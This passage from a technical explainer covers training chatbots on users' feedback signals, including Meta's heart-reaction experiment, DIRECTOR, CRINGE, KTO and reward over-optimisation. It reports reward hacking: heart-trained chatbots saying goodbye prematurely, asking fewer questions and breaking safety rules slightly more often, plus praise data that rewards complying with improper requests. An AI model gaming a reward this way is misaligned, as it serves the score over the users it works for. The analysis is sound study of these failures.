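Developers seldom train on users' labels alone. They usually add other aims by taking a weighted sum of rewards, but a very high reward for one aim can then offset a low reward for another. Wang and colleagues give the example of two replies judged on two properties. The first reply has a 90% chance of counting as good on each property, and the second has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Adding the log-odds $z$ for the two properties gives both replies the same total. But if the judgments are independent, the first reply has an 81% chance of being good on both properties, and the second has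 about a 45% chance.

Adding logarithms of probabilities avoids this, because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. The reward then estimates the chance that the reply is good in every respect. In the kettle example, suppose a second classifier gives the true answers a 95% chance of being accurate and the false promise 5%. With both rewards and $\beta = 1$, the false promise falls from 25% of replies to under 2%. The friendly farewell still becomes more common relative to the plain answer, because both are accurate and the farewell pleases more users.

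Xu, Helenowski and colleagues object to using one weighted sum for every prompt. A mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may suit an ordinary question, they argue, but produce a risky answer to a dangerous one. They sort prompts into tasks instead, and each task has its own reward model, rules and settings. The system computes a separate update for each task and adds the updates together:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\sum_{l}\rho_l\, g_l,$$

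where $g_l$ is the update from task $l$ and $\rho_l$ is its weight. One of their five tasks used likes and dislikes from annotators who chatted with the model.

This arrangement keeps a safety reward from interfering with answers to cooking questions. The drawback is that no reply has to score well on two reward models, so a reply to an ordinary user's prompt can earn a high reward for warmth alone. The helpfulness model affects that reply only through what the chat model has learned from other prompts.

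### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Han and colleagues used this system to train a chatbot on live users' reactions. They looked for a signal that was common enough to collect, plainly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. Heart reactions met these conditions and were more strongly linked to retention than thumbs-up reactions, though Han and colleagues admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes".

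The heart classifier then predicted how ten versions of the chat model would do in A/B tests, with the correlation of 0.95 already described. Han and colleagues propose using the score to block releases that would lower the rate of hearts, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, facts and safety. But none of the ten versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the correlation shows only that the score is a good guide to models that haven't been optimised for it. Predicting the behaviour of models that have is harder. Han and colleagues caution that retention and other long-term signals can also be much harder to predict.

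The researchers started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and trained three chatbots with CRRAFT, drawing four candidate responses per prompt. Each run took about 10,000 steps of 128 examples, on 256 H100 processors for one to two days. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. The weight on hearts was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for a version they call moderate and 0.3 for one they call aggressive. Each reward had its own prompts, and those for hearts came from real use of Meta AI.

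They then assigned users at random to the three chatbots, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Hearts per 100,000 replies | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Mean heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Mean helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
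| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is large in relative terms, but it only raised the share of replies that got a heart from 0.100% to 0.128%, or about one extra heart for every 3,600 replies. With every version, more than 99.8% of replies got no heart, and we can't tell from the experiment whether users liked those replies more or less than before.

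Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model trained on comparisons is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every score would shrink the 16% loss to about 4%. The differences between scores are more informative, and by that measure both versions lost some helpfulness, but the aggressive one hadn't become useless. If the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 from the baseline were the same on every prompt, the helpfulness model's scores would imply that an annotator would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure would be just under 52%.

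The change in safety fits the heart classifier's bias against proper refusals. Even with the separate safety reward, both versions trained on hearts broke the safety rules a little more often than the baseline and wrongly refused a little less often. Tripling the weight on hearts made neither effect larger, and the study gives no margins of error for them, so some of the difference may be noise. The safety reward applied only to its own adversarial prompts, which may also have contributed to the change. When a user's ordinary prompt called for a refusal, only the heart classifier scored the candidates.

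### More goodbyes and fewer questions

The most visible change was a brighter tone, with more exclamation marks. Replies stayed about the same length. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where they were also most common in the training data.

The chatbots also learned to end conversations. The share of replies containing "bye" nearly quadrupled in the aggressive version, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version said goodbye each time.

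This follows from the training data, where people often tapped a heart to close a conversation and messages with "bye" got hearts at twice the average rate. The formula for the best model gives a rough estimate of the effect. Conditioning on a heart would raise the share of such messages from 0.72% to about 1.4%, and $\beta = 0.5$ would raise it to about 2.9%. Meta's training differed from this calculation in several ways, but the observed 2.0% and 2.8% are in the same range, so a reward that favoured farewells is enough to explain the increase.

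Han and colleagues count only the aggressive version as visibly reward hacking, because the moderate one didn't repeat its goodbyes. That seems lenient, since the moderate version's rate of "bye" almost tripled and its follow-up questions fell as much as the aggressive version's.

Goodbyes account for little of the gain in hearts. If the extra messages with "bye" still earned hearts at twice the average rate, they would add about 0.002 percentage points to the heart rate, out of a total gain of 0.028. The warmer tone may explain much of the rest.

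Shorter conversations could also explain some of the increase. The study counts hearts per prompt, and people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. If a chatbot cut the average conversation from five replies to four, and each conversation received as many hearts as before, the rate would rise by 25% without anyone being happier. Hearts per user would have been a safer measure. Han and colleagues don't report conversation lengths or retention for the three versions, although the link between hearts and retention was one of their reasons for choosing hearts as the signal.

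One suggested way to prevent needless farewells is to optimise for hearts only among replies that the helpfulness model scores highly. In principle, that would allow a goodbye when the user is leaving but not in reply to a greeting.

### How certain are the gains?

Random assignment is a strength of the experiment, but the published margins of error are too narrow. Han and colleagues assigned users to groups, yet calculated the uncertainty as though each prompt were independent. One person sends many prompts, and some people tap hearts much more readily than others. If a few people who tap hearts often land in one group by chance, that group's rate of hearts rises whatever the chatbot does.

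By the paper's calculation, the moderate version's gain has a p-value of 0.034 and a 95% interval from 0.7% to 19%. Clustering of hearts by user would increase the variance, and an increase of only 17% would raise the p-value above 0.05. If every user who gave any hearts gave exactly two, the variance would double, the interval would run from about −3% to +22%, and the p-value would be 0.13.

The aggressive version's result is much more robust, with a published p-value of about four in a billion. Under the same simple model, each user who gave hearts would have to give about nine before that result became doubtful. This is possible on a companionship app but seems unlikely for a general assistant. The large gain also lends some support to the small one, since it would be odd if a weight of 0.3 raised the heart rate and a weight of 0.1 had no effect.

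The calculation uses exactly a million prompts per version, but Han and colleagues report at least that many, so the true margins may be narrower. The baseline heart rate of 0.1% also looks rounded, which could change the figures. Han and colleagues could settle the matter by resampling their existing data by user instead of by prompt.

### Users' judgments in place of annotators'

Han and colleagues argue that training on annotators' preferences optimises for what researchers think users want. The aggressive version earned more hearts, but a model of annotators' judgments scored it lower. Annotators may overlook something users value, or users may give hearts to warm answers even when those answers are less useful. The premature goodbyes suggest that the second explanation accounts for at least part of the change. People who tap hearts also aren't a representative sample of users.

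Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a broader case against annotated data in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. They say it captures static judgments made outside real conversations, and that it grows with the labelling budget instead of with use. In samples of 500, prompts from WildChat scored higher for variety in meaning than those in two annotated datasets, by a wide margin for one (0.865 against 0.751) but a small one for the other (0.848). But more varied prompts don't show that users judge the replies better than annotators would.

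In their survey of 5,000 WildChat users, a language model read each user's conversations and inferred that 84.5% wanted a serious, professional tone and 4.9% a casual, friendly one. This suggests that hearts reflect a narrow range of tastes. People use Meta AI for different things than WildChat, so the figures may not apply there. But a reward based on the few users who tap hearts could easily make a chatbot chattier than most people want.

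Jin and colleagues therefore built a reward that depends on the user. They had a model summarise each person's past conversations as a short description of their preferences. The chat model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote 64 replies to each request, and an existing reward model scored them using that description. Training then raised the probability of the highest-scoring reply relative to the lowest, with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.01$. After an adjustment for length, the trained model won 77.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, more than any baseline.

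Another method had the model rewrite a reply using the user's follow-up message, then trained it to prefer the rewrite. This raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, though the follow-ups there came from simulated users. Reinforcement learning also beat plain imitation of the preferred replies, and careful filtering of the noisy user data was essential.

None of this took place on a live product. The WildChat users had been talking to ChatGPT, and Jin and colleagues replaced its replies with new ones from Llama to avoid training on its output. As a result, users' complaints in the training data are paired with replies those users never saw. *CharacterFlywheel*, by contrast, covers repeated rounds of training and release with real users. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) still calls it unclear how to learn directly from such conversations,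 and proposes using the context, the reply and the user's next message, without a separate label.

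## Learning from the labels without a separate reward model

A satisfaction classifier is an extra model to train, and the chat model can learn its mistakes. A developer can instead train the chat model directly on the replies that users labelled. Good labels are easier to use than bad ones, because a bad label doesn't supply a better reply to imitate.

### Imitating only the good replies

The simplest method fine-tunes the chat model only on replies labeled good. If the logged replies came from the same chat model and users rated all of them, a model that imitated the good replies perfectly would sample from $P(y \mid x, s=1)$. Training on $\log r$ with $\beta = 1$ would give the same model, but the simpler method doesn't require estimating a score.

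With a classifier, the developer can change the chatbot's replies more by lowering $\beta$ or drawing more candidates. The labels fix the size of the change with imitation, and it is small when most labels are good. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of ratings in a sample of Claude conversations were thumbs-up in October 2024, and 73.4% in November. If those rates held for every prompt, imitation would make a reply that always earns a thumbs-up only about a third more likely.

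### Building the classifier into the chat model

*DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) keeps a classifier but makes it part of the chat model. The chat model's final layer, called the language-modelling head, produces the next-token probabilities. DIRECTOR adds a second head that reads the same vector as the language-modelling head and estimates, for every possible next token, the probability of a good label if that token comes next.

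Training uses two losses. The first is the usual supervised loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$, on text worth imitating. The second uses labelled replies, both good and bad. Write $c(y_t)$ for the second head's estimate at token $y_t$. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} = -\sum_t \Big[s\log c(y_t) + (1-s)\log\big(1-c(y_t)\big)\Big],$$

where every token takes the label of the whole reply, unless annotators have labelled tokens individually. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$. When the chatbot writes, it multiplies the two heads' outputs:

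$$P(y_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\;\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\;c(y_t)^{\gamma},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The developer can change $\gamma$ after training, and $\gamma = 0$ restores the ordinary chat model.

Suppose the chatbot has written "You can" to the man with the kettle. The next word is either "claim", with probability 0.6, which leads to the free repair, or "still", with probability 0.4, which leads to a false promise of a refund. If the second head gives these words 0.3 and 0.9, multiplying by the probabilities yields 0.18 and 0.36. After normalization, "claim" falls to 0.33 and "still" rises to 0.67. With $\gamma = 2$, they become 0.14 and 0.86.

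The rule comes from Bayes' theorem. If both heads were exact and $\gamma$ were 1, each step would give the next-token probability conditional on a good label, and multiplying the steps would give $P(y \mid x, s=1)$ again. DIRECTOR therefore has the same ideal target as imitating good replies, but it also learns from bad ones. Raising $\gamma$ has much the same effect as lowering $\beta$. Unlike reranking, DIRECTOR can avoid a bad reply before generating all of it.

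Arora and colleagues tested DIRECTOR on toxic comments from Wikipedia, using a chat model with 400 million parameters. An independent classifier judged 60.7% of the original model's replies safe, compared with 74.6% after reranking and 90.3% with DIRECTOR. Quality in ordinary conversation, measured by word overlap with human replies, barely changed. In a human evaluation of 150 samples, DIRECTOR gave 107 safe replies and the original model gave 54. DIRECTOR took 0.32 seconds per reply, compared with 0.23 for the original model and about 2 for a method that runs a separate classifier on candidate tokens.

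Toxicity is a favourable case because it often shows in single words, while whether a reply served its user may depend on a fact stated three sentences later. Each label also trains only the second head's output for the token that appeared, leaving the other outputs untrained. Arora and colleagues added a penalty that pulls those outputs towards 0.5, which raised the share of safe replies to 93.3%.

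### The FITS experiment

Xu and colleagues compared DIRECTOR with reranking and other methods using the same labels from the Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search (FITS) dataset. The two chatbots they tried to improve date from 2021 and 2022 and initially gave poor answers more than half the time, but the comparison is still useful because few public studies test so many methods side by side.

First, 152 crowdworkers defined 1,108 tasks, such as finding healthy recipes or child-friendly resorts in Nassau. Over about six months, more than 700 workers then helped collect over 14,000 dialogues with chatbots, most of which could search the internet. For each reply they marked as bad, workers gave an explanation and supplied a better search query, a relevant passage from the search results, or a better reply. The system used this correction to continue, so that one bad reply didn't ruin the rest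 of the conversation.

The experiment used two base models of about 3 billion parameters each, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR. SeeKeR writes out relevant knowledge from its search results before it replies. Three methods used only the binary labels: reranking, DIRECTOR, and fine-tuning on top-ranked replies, which Xu and colleagues call reward-based learning. Other methods used the explanations or corrections. Crowdworkers then talked to the resulting chatbots, marked each reply, and gave a final rating out of five.

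| Method | BlenderBot 2, good replies | BlenderBot 2, rating | SeeKeR, good replies | SeeKeR, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 33.2% | 3.09 | 49.3% | 3.52 |
| Reranking | 36.1% | 3.00 | 53.7% | 3.55 |
| Reward-based learning | 36.4% | 2.83 | – | – |
| DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 3.07 | 55.5% | 3.48 |
| Written explanations | 37.0% | 3.22 | 51.3% | 3.55 |
| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 3.37 | 52.2% | 3.47 |
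| Corrections to the search steps | 42.0% | 3.35 | 56.7% | 3.64 |
| DIRECTOR with search corrections | 47.0% | 3.38 | 59.1% | 3.73 |

In their preprint, Xu and colleagues mark SeeKeR's gains from reranking, DIRECTOR and corrected replies as significant at the 5% level. For BlenderBot 2, they mark DIRECTOR's 37.8% but not the smaller gains from reranking and reward-based learning. They also leave the larger gains from corrections unmarked, so the marking for that model looks incomplete. Distinguishing 36.1% from 33.2% takes roughly 2,000 rated replies per model, and distinguishing 37.8% from 33.2% takes roughly 800. These figures assume that replies are independent, but replies in one conversation share a worker and a task, so the real requirement is higher.

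Written corrections improved BlenderBot 2 more than binary labels did, but binary labels improved SeeKeR more. This may be because BlenderBot 2 often had no good reply to favour, whereas SeeKeR wrote good replies about half the time and mainly needed to choose them more often. Reranking can only pick a good reply if the model has written one, which fits this explanation, but the experiment doesn't test it. A binary label on the final reply also doesn't identify which step went wrong, and such labels did little to improve the search steps. Corrections to those steps cut the share of BlenderBot 2's replies with a bad search query from 12.1% to 8.4%, while DIRECTOR alone cut it only to 11.4%.

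BlenderBot 2's final ratings fell with all three binary methods, even though its share of good replies rose. The drops were 0.02 for DIRECTOR and 0.09 for reranking, which are small enough to be noise, but 0.26 for reward-based learning. Perhaps a chatbot can give more acceptable individual replies without making more progress on the task. SeeKeR's rating barely changed when it was trained with the binary methods or on corrected replies, so its gain in good replies didn't improve the overall impression either.

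Reward-based learning also did worse than DIRECTOR on word overlap with the reference replies. It lowered BlenderBot 2's score from 14.7 to 14.2 on familiar tasks and from 15.3 to 14.3 on new ones, while DIRECTOR raised the scores to 16.2 and 17.6. On SeeKeR, DIRECTOR improved overlap only on the validation data, from 18.1 to 19.1. Its scores on the two test sets were 18.2 and 20.7, compared with 18.2 and 20.8 without feedback.

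The paper is inconsistent about which methods people evaluated. It says they evaluated only reranking and DIRECTOR, because reward-based learning had done worse on automatic measures, but the results table includes human ratings for reward-based learning on BlenderBot 2. The version that Xu and colleagues published at ACL in 2023 has the same sentence and table. The ratings are probably genuine, since the table also breaks down that model's errors, but they deserve a little less trust than the rest.

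All these labels came from paid workers who had to judge every reply. Xu and colleagues warn that asking ordinary users for detailed corrections might discourage them from using the chatbot. The binary methods are therefore easier to use in a real product, even though corrections to the search steps worked better for both models.

### Pushing bad replies down

A chat model can also learn from a bad reply by making its words less likely. Unlikelihood training reverses the usual loss and minimises

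$$-\sum_t \log\big(1-\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\big)$$

over the tokens of bad replies. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds only 0.01, so the pressure fades once a token is rare. The loss does not specify which tokens should replace it.

*The CRINGE Loss* (2022) adds a comparison between each token in a bad reply and an alternative sampled from the model's most likely tokens at that point. The loss is $-\log\sigma(a^+ - a^-)$, where $a^-$ and $a^+$ are the model's logits (its outputs before conversion to probabilities) for the bad token and the alternative. This moves probability towards a token the model might plausibly have written, though nobody has checked that it is better. Both losses also penalise every token of a bad reply, including the harmless ones.

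In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used CRINGE to train BlenderBot 3x on feedback from the public. They studied 227,000 conversations that adults in the United States had with BlenderBot 3 between August and November 2022. Nearly a third of the users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. About 2% of the chatbot's replies received a thumbs-up, and about the same share received a thumbs-down.

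Three crowdworkers then judged a sample of the replies. They considered 89.7% of the liked replies good, but also 82.5% of the replies without a rating, so a thumbs-up added little information. Dislikes were more informative, although the workers still considered about half of the disliked replies good. The share they considered good was 38% for replies that users had called off-topic and 53% for those users had called nonsensical. A loss that lowers the probability of every disliked reply would therefore penalize many replies that other people find acceptable.

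The researchers tried several ways of using this data on a 3-billion-parameter version. They scored the results by measuring word overlap with expert-written replies and by using their main classifier, which they had trained on users' ratings, crowdworkers' judgments and safety data.

| Training data added | Replies the classifier judged good | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 16.5 |
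| All chatbot replies, imitated | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Labels from a classifier trained on users' ratings | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Good labels only, from the main classifier | 90.3% | 16.6 |
| Good and bad labels, from the main classifier | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, after a second round | 94.5% | 17.8 |

Training directly on the users' ratings brought no significant gain, and the word-overlap score fell. The same ratings were more useful when the researchers first trained a classifier on them and used it to label all the chatbot's replies. The classifier extended a few ratings to a much larger dataset and smoothed out some individual errors. This is strong evidence against leaving out the classifier when labels are sparse. The percentages in the middle column are inflated for models trained on the main classifier's labels, because that classifier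 also served as the judge. On word overlap, the chatbot trained with the classifier built from users' ratings scored only 0.3 higher than the original model.

Imitating good replies alone gave almost all of the improvement on the first measure, and adding the bad ones mainly improved the overlap. Bad examples can do harm on their own. When Xu and colleagues applied CRINGE to unsafe replies without examples of what to say instead, the share of replies the classifier judged good fell from 90.4% to 71.3%, and the chatbot often became incoherent. They fixed this by training it to give a polite refusal in unsafe conversations and to avoid that refusal in safe ones. The share returned to 90.4%, and safety in the most adversarial conversations rose from 59.8% to 99.6%.

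The final 175-billion-parameter model went through three rounds of CRINGE training. Crowdworkers marked 85.3% of the original BlenderBot 3's replies as good, rising to 88.7% after the first round, 90.9% after the second and 94.4% after the third. Public users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of the new chatbot's replies, compared with 2.12% for the old one, and a thumbs-down to 1.40%, compared with 1.63%. The live comparison covered only 957 conversations. If these were of average length and split evenly between the models, the new chatbot received roughly a dozen fewer thumbs-down than the old one.

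BlenderBot 3x shows that a public chatbot can improve with its users' help, but the gain can't be attributed to their ratings alone. The researchers also used crowdworkers' judgments and an updated safety classifier, accepted labels only when the classifier was at least 80% confident, and added rules to catch repetition and bad punctuation. They discarded good labels from users who had written unsafe messages.

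### KTO and its reference point

Newer methods get a reward from the chat model's own probabilities. Write $m(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ for how much more likely a reply has become since training began. Rearranging the formula for the best model gives

$$R(x,y) = \beta\, m(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x),$$

so $\beta m$ works as a reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses this for paired comparisons. It minimises $-\log\sigma\big(\beta m(x,y_w) - \beta m(x,y_l)\big)$, and the unknown term $Z(x)$ cancels because both replies answer the same prompt.

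A reply with a thumbs-up has no partner, so nothing cancels. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replace the missing partner with a reference point,

$$m_0 = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

which is the average of $m$ over the chat model's own replies. The loss on one labelled reply is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(m-m_0)\big)\big] & \text{if the label is good,}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(m_0-m)\big)\big] & \text{if the label is bad,}\end{cases}$$

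where $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are weights for desirable and undesirable replies. A good reply lowers the loss only if its probability has grown by more than the reference point.

Computing $m_0$ exactly would require generating many new replies, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it. They pair each prompt in a small batch with the reply to a different prompt, average $m$ over these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with 0. If training has made cheerful phrases more likely everywhere, the average rises along with $m$, so a cheerful reply gains no advantage from them. The estimate is biased but takes little compute, and they treat it as a constant during training.

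KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses from a reference point. In their experiments with money, people typically felt losses more strongly than equal gains. But KTO's default weights for good and bad examples are equal, and Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. This is roughly the reverse of what the experiments found, so the theory seems to explain the shape of KTO's loss function better than its weights.

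### One update, and many

With $t = \beta(m - m_0)$, one step of training on a labelled reply is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta \pm \alpha\,\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(t)\big(1-\sigma(t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

with a plus for a good label and a minus for a bad one. At the start the chat model equals the reference model, so $m$, $m_0$ and $t$ are all 0. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the factor in front of the gradient is $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.025$, times the step size $\alpha$.

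In the kettle example, the chat model gives the plain correct answer 60% of the time, the correct answer with a farewell 30% and the false promise 10%. The man rejected the version with the farewell. Suppose the model stores one adjustable number per reply and training takes a deliberately large step, $\alpha = 40$. The version with the farewell falls to 11%, the plain answer rises to 81%, and the false promise falls to 8%. The man's label contains no information about the plain answer, which gains only because it was already the most likely.

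The users' preference for the false promise appears over many labels. If users press thumbs-up at the earlier rates of 20%, 40% and 80%, and thumbs-down otherwise, the average step of the same size moves the three shares to 55%, 33% and 12%.

KTO also treats popularity differently from a classifier's score. If a share $q$ of users like a reply and the two weights are equal to 1, the average loss on it is

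$$q\big(1-\sigma(t)\big) + (1-q)\,\sigma(t) = q + (1-2q)\,\sigma(t).$$

With the reference point held fixed, this falls steadily as $t$ rises if $q$ is above one half, and rises steadily if $q$ is below. Training therefore pushes a reply that 51% of users like in the same direction as one that 99% like, but more weakly. Long training would turn the labels into something like a majority vote.

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), which *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) discusses alongside KTO, uses cross-entropy on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels instead. Its average loss on a reply is lowest when $\sigma(t) = q$, so if 51% of users like a reply, $\sigma(t)$ settles at 0.51. The reference point inside $t$ differs from KTO's. Apart from that offset, $\beta m$ settles at the log-odds of a good label. BCO should therefore produce roughly the same model as using a classifier's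 raw output $z$ as the reward, without training a separate classifier.

Ethayarajh and colleagues defend KTO's loss on the grounds that the factor $\sigma(t)(1-\sigma(t))$ shrinks when $t$ is far from 0. If the model keeps making a reply labelled good less likely, the label may be wrong, and KTO gradually ignores that reply. They acknowledge that KTO may also ignore examples that are correct but hard to learn. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* cites as an advantage of BCO that its gradients remain informative across examples.

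The protection against wrong labels is limited. Every reply starts at $t = 0$, where the factor is largest, so mislabelled replies have full influence early in training. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reply has to move 42 nats from the reference point before its influence falls to about 6% of the initial value. The factor also doesn't protect against a bias that most users share, because the model can fit it easily.

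### Tests of KTO

Most of the evidence for KTO comes from annotators' comparisons, which Ethayarajh and colleagues split into single replies, labelling the preferred one desirable and the other undesirable. GPT-4 judged KTO about as good as DPO or better on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. On a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr scored 53.5% when trained with KTO and 40.0% when trained with DPO. Removing the reference point lowered the KTO score to 49.5%, and replacing KTO's value function with a logarithmic one, closer to cross-entropy, lowered it to 42.5%.

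They also tested whether KTO depended on the pairs by keeping only one reply per prompt. It still scored 50.0% on the mathematics problems. On conversations from OpenAssistant, an open dataset, this version beat the reference replies 63.1% of the time, while DPO beat them 60.0% of the time. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the difference could be chance. In another test, they discarded 90% of the desirable replies and raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate, and KTO still outperformed DPO.

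These results show that KTO can handle unpaired and unbalanced labels, but they leave open whether it can handle users' labels, because the annotators followed instructions, chose between two replies to the same prompt, and rated every pair.

In 2025, Liu and colleagues tried KTO on feedback from real conversations in LMSYS and WildChat, as a baseline for their method of training on rewritten replies. They treated replies that users praised as desirable and replies that users complained about as undesirable. This avoids a reward model but still needs a model to classify what users wrote. Liu and colleagues had also found that some of the praise in these data was for not refusing an improper request, and training on that praise encourages the chatbot to comply more often.

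### The labels keep their bias

Without a classifier, the developer has one less model to hold in memory, and the chat model can't exploit a classifier's bad guesses about unfamiliar replies. It learns only from replies that people judged. But those replies become outdated as the model changes, and its new replies have no labels. The BlenderBot 3x researchers used their classifier to label each new version's replies before the next round. A developer without a classifier has to release the chatbot and wait for users to rate its replies, and has no classifier score for testing it beforehand.

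KTO's pair of weights can balance the thumbs-up and thumbs-down totals, but it can't correct for who gives the ratings or which conversations they rate. Claude's October sample had about 3.1 thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, so the recommended rule would set $\lambda_U$ between 2.1 and 3.1 with $\lambda_D = 1$. *Who's in Charge?* cautions that the people who rate replies are a self-selected group, and that the conversations they rate may differ from typical use.

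In the invented case with the farewells, plain replies and replies with a farewell satisfied the same number of users, but plain replies received 70 thumbs-up and replies with a farewell received 140. Each kind received 150 thumbs-down. To balance the 210 thumbs-up against the 300 thumbs-down, a developer would give each thumbs-up a weight of 1.43. At the start of training, plain replies would then have a total weight of 100 pushing them up and 150 pushing them down, while replies with a farewell would have 200 and 150. KTO would therefore make farewells more common, even though they satisfied no additional users.

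## When the score rises and the replies do not improve

A developer who picks the highest-scoring reply will often pick one whose score is too high. A reply can rank first because users would like it or because the classifier has made an error, and the ranking doesn't show which. If the developer keeps selecting more strongly for high scores, the scores can go on rising after the replies have stopped improving, or while they get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

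### How selection picks up error

Take $z$, the classifier's output before the function $\sigma$ turns it into a score, and write it as

$$z = Q + E.$$

Here $Q$ is what an error-free classifier would output, which depends only on how often users would label the reply good, and $E$ is the classifier's error. For now we call $Q$ quality, leaving aside whether a good label means that the reply served the user.

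Suppose that across the possible replies to one prompt, quality $Q$ and error $E$ are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum $z$ then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The largest of four draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of four replies has a $z$ that is on average $1.03 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 1.46$ above the mean. Because quality and error vary equally, only half of that gain, 0.73, is quality, and the rest is error.

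Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal variables:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid z] = \mathbb{E}[Q] + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{\operatorname{Var}(Q)+\operatorname{Var}(E)}\,\big(z - \mathbb{E}[z]\big).$$

A perfect classifier would have gained 1.03, so even this very noisy one achieves 71% of the possible improvement. But a developer who judges the gain by the classifier's scores will think it is twice as large as it really is. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

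More selection never lowers quality in this model. With 16 candidates, $z$ rises by 2.50 and quality by 1.25, still half as much. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only kind of error, true quality would always rise with the score. They observed quality falling, so there must also be another kind of error.

### A few enormous errors

The errors may not be normally distributed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$ as $t$ grows, so extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution.

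Suppose quality is normally distributed, as before, but the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ for any $t$ above 1. One reply in a hundred has an error above 10, while fewer than one in three million has a quality above 5. Nearly all replies with $z$ above 10 therefore score that high because of error alone, and their average quality is only about 0.2 above the mean. For replies with $z$ above 100, average quality is only about 0.02 above the mean. If errors were normal, a reply with $z$ above 10 would be extremely rare, but its quality would be about 5. With heavy-tailed errors, the whole gain in quality eventually disappears as more candidates are drawn.

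Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for selection above a threshold, when errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They also prove that a KL penalty doesn't rule out the problem. In the example, one reply in a million has an error above 1,000. If a chat model gave such replies one time in a thousand instead, its average reward would rise by about 2, with a KL divergence of about 0.006 nats. The other 99.9% of its replies would be no better than before. With still rarer and larger errors, the average reward can be arbitrarily high and the divergence arbitrarily small.

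This shows that such a model exists, but Kwa and colleagues add that training may not find it. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. Rewards for random strings of tokens looked normal for the smaller model and were ambiguous for the larger. A direct search for strings with very high rewards found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best one for 1% of replies would take more than 13 nats and raise the average reward by two or three hundredths of a point. These results are reassuring about those two models, though both were small and the test measured rewards instead of errors.

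A satisfaction classifier has some protection here, because its score can't exceed 1. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic version of the problem. The protection disappears if the developer uses $z$ as the reward. Even with a bounded score, the classifier can still be wrong, for instance by giving 0.95 to a false promise.

### Replies the classifier never saw

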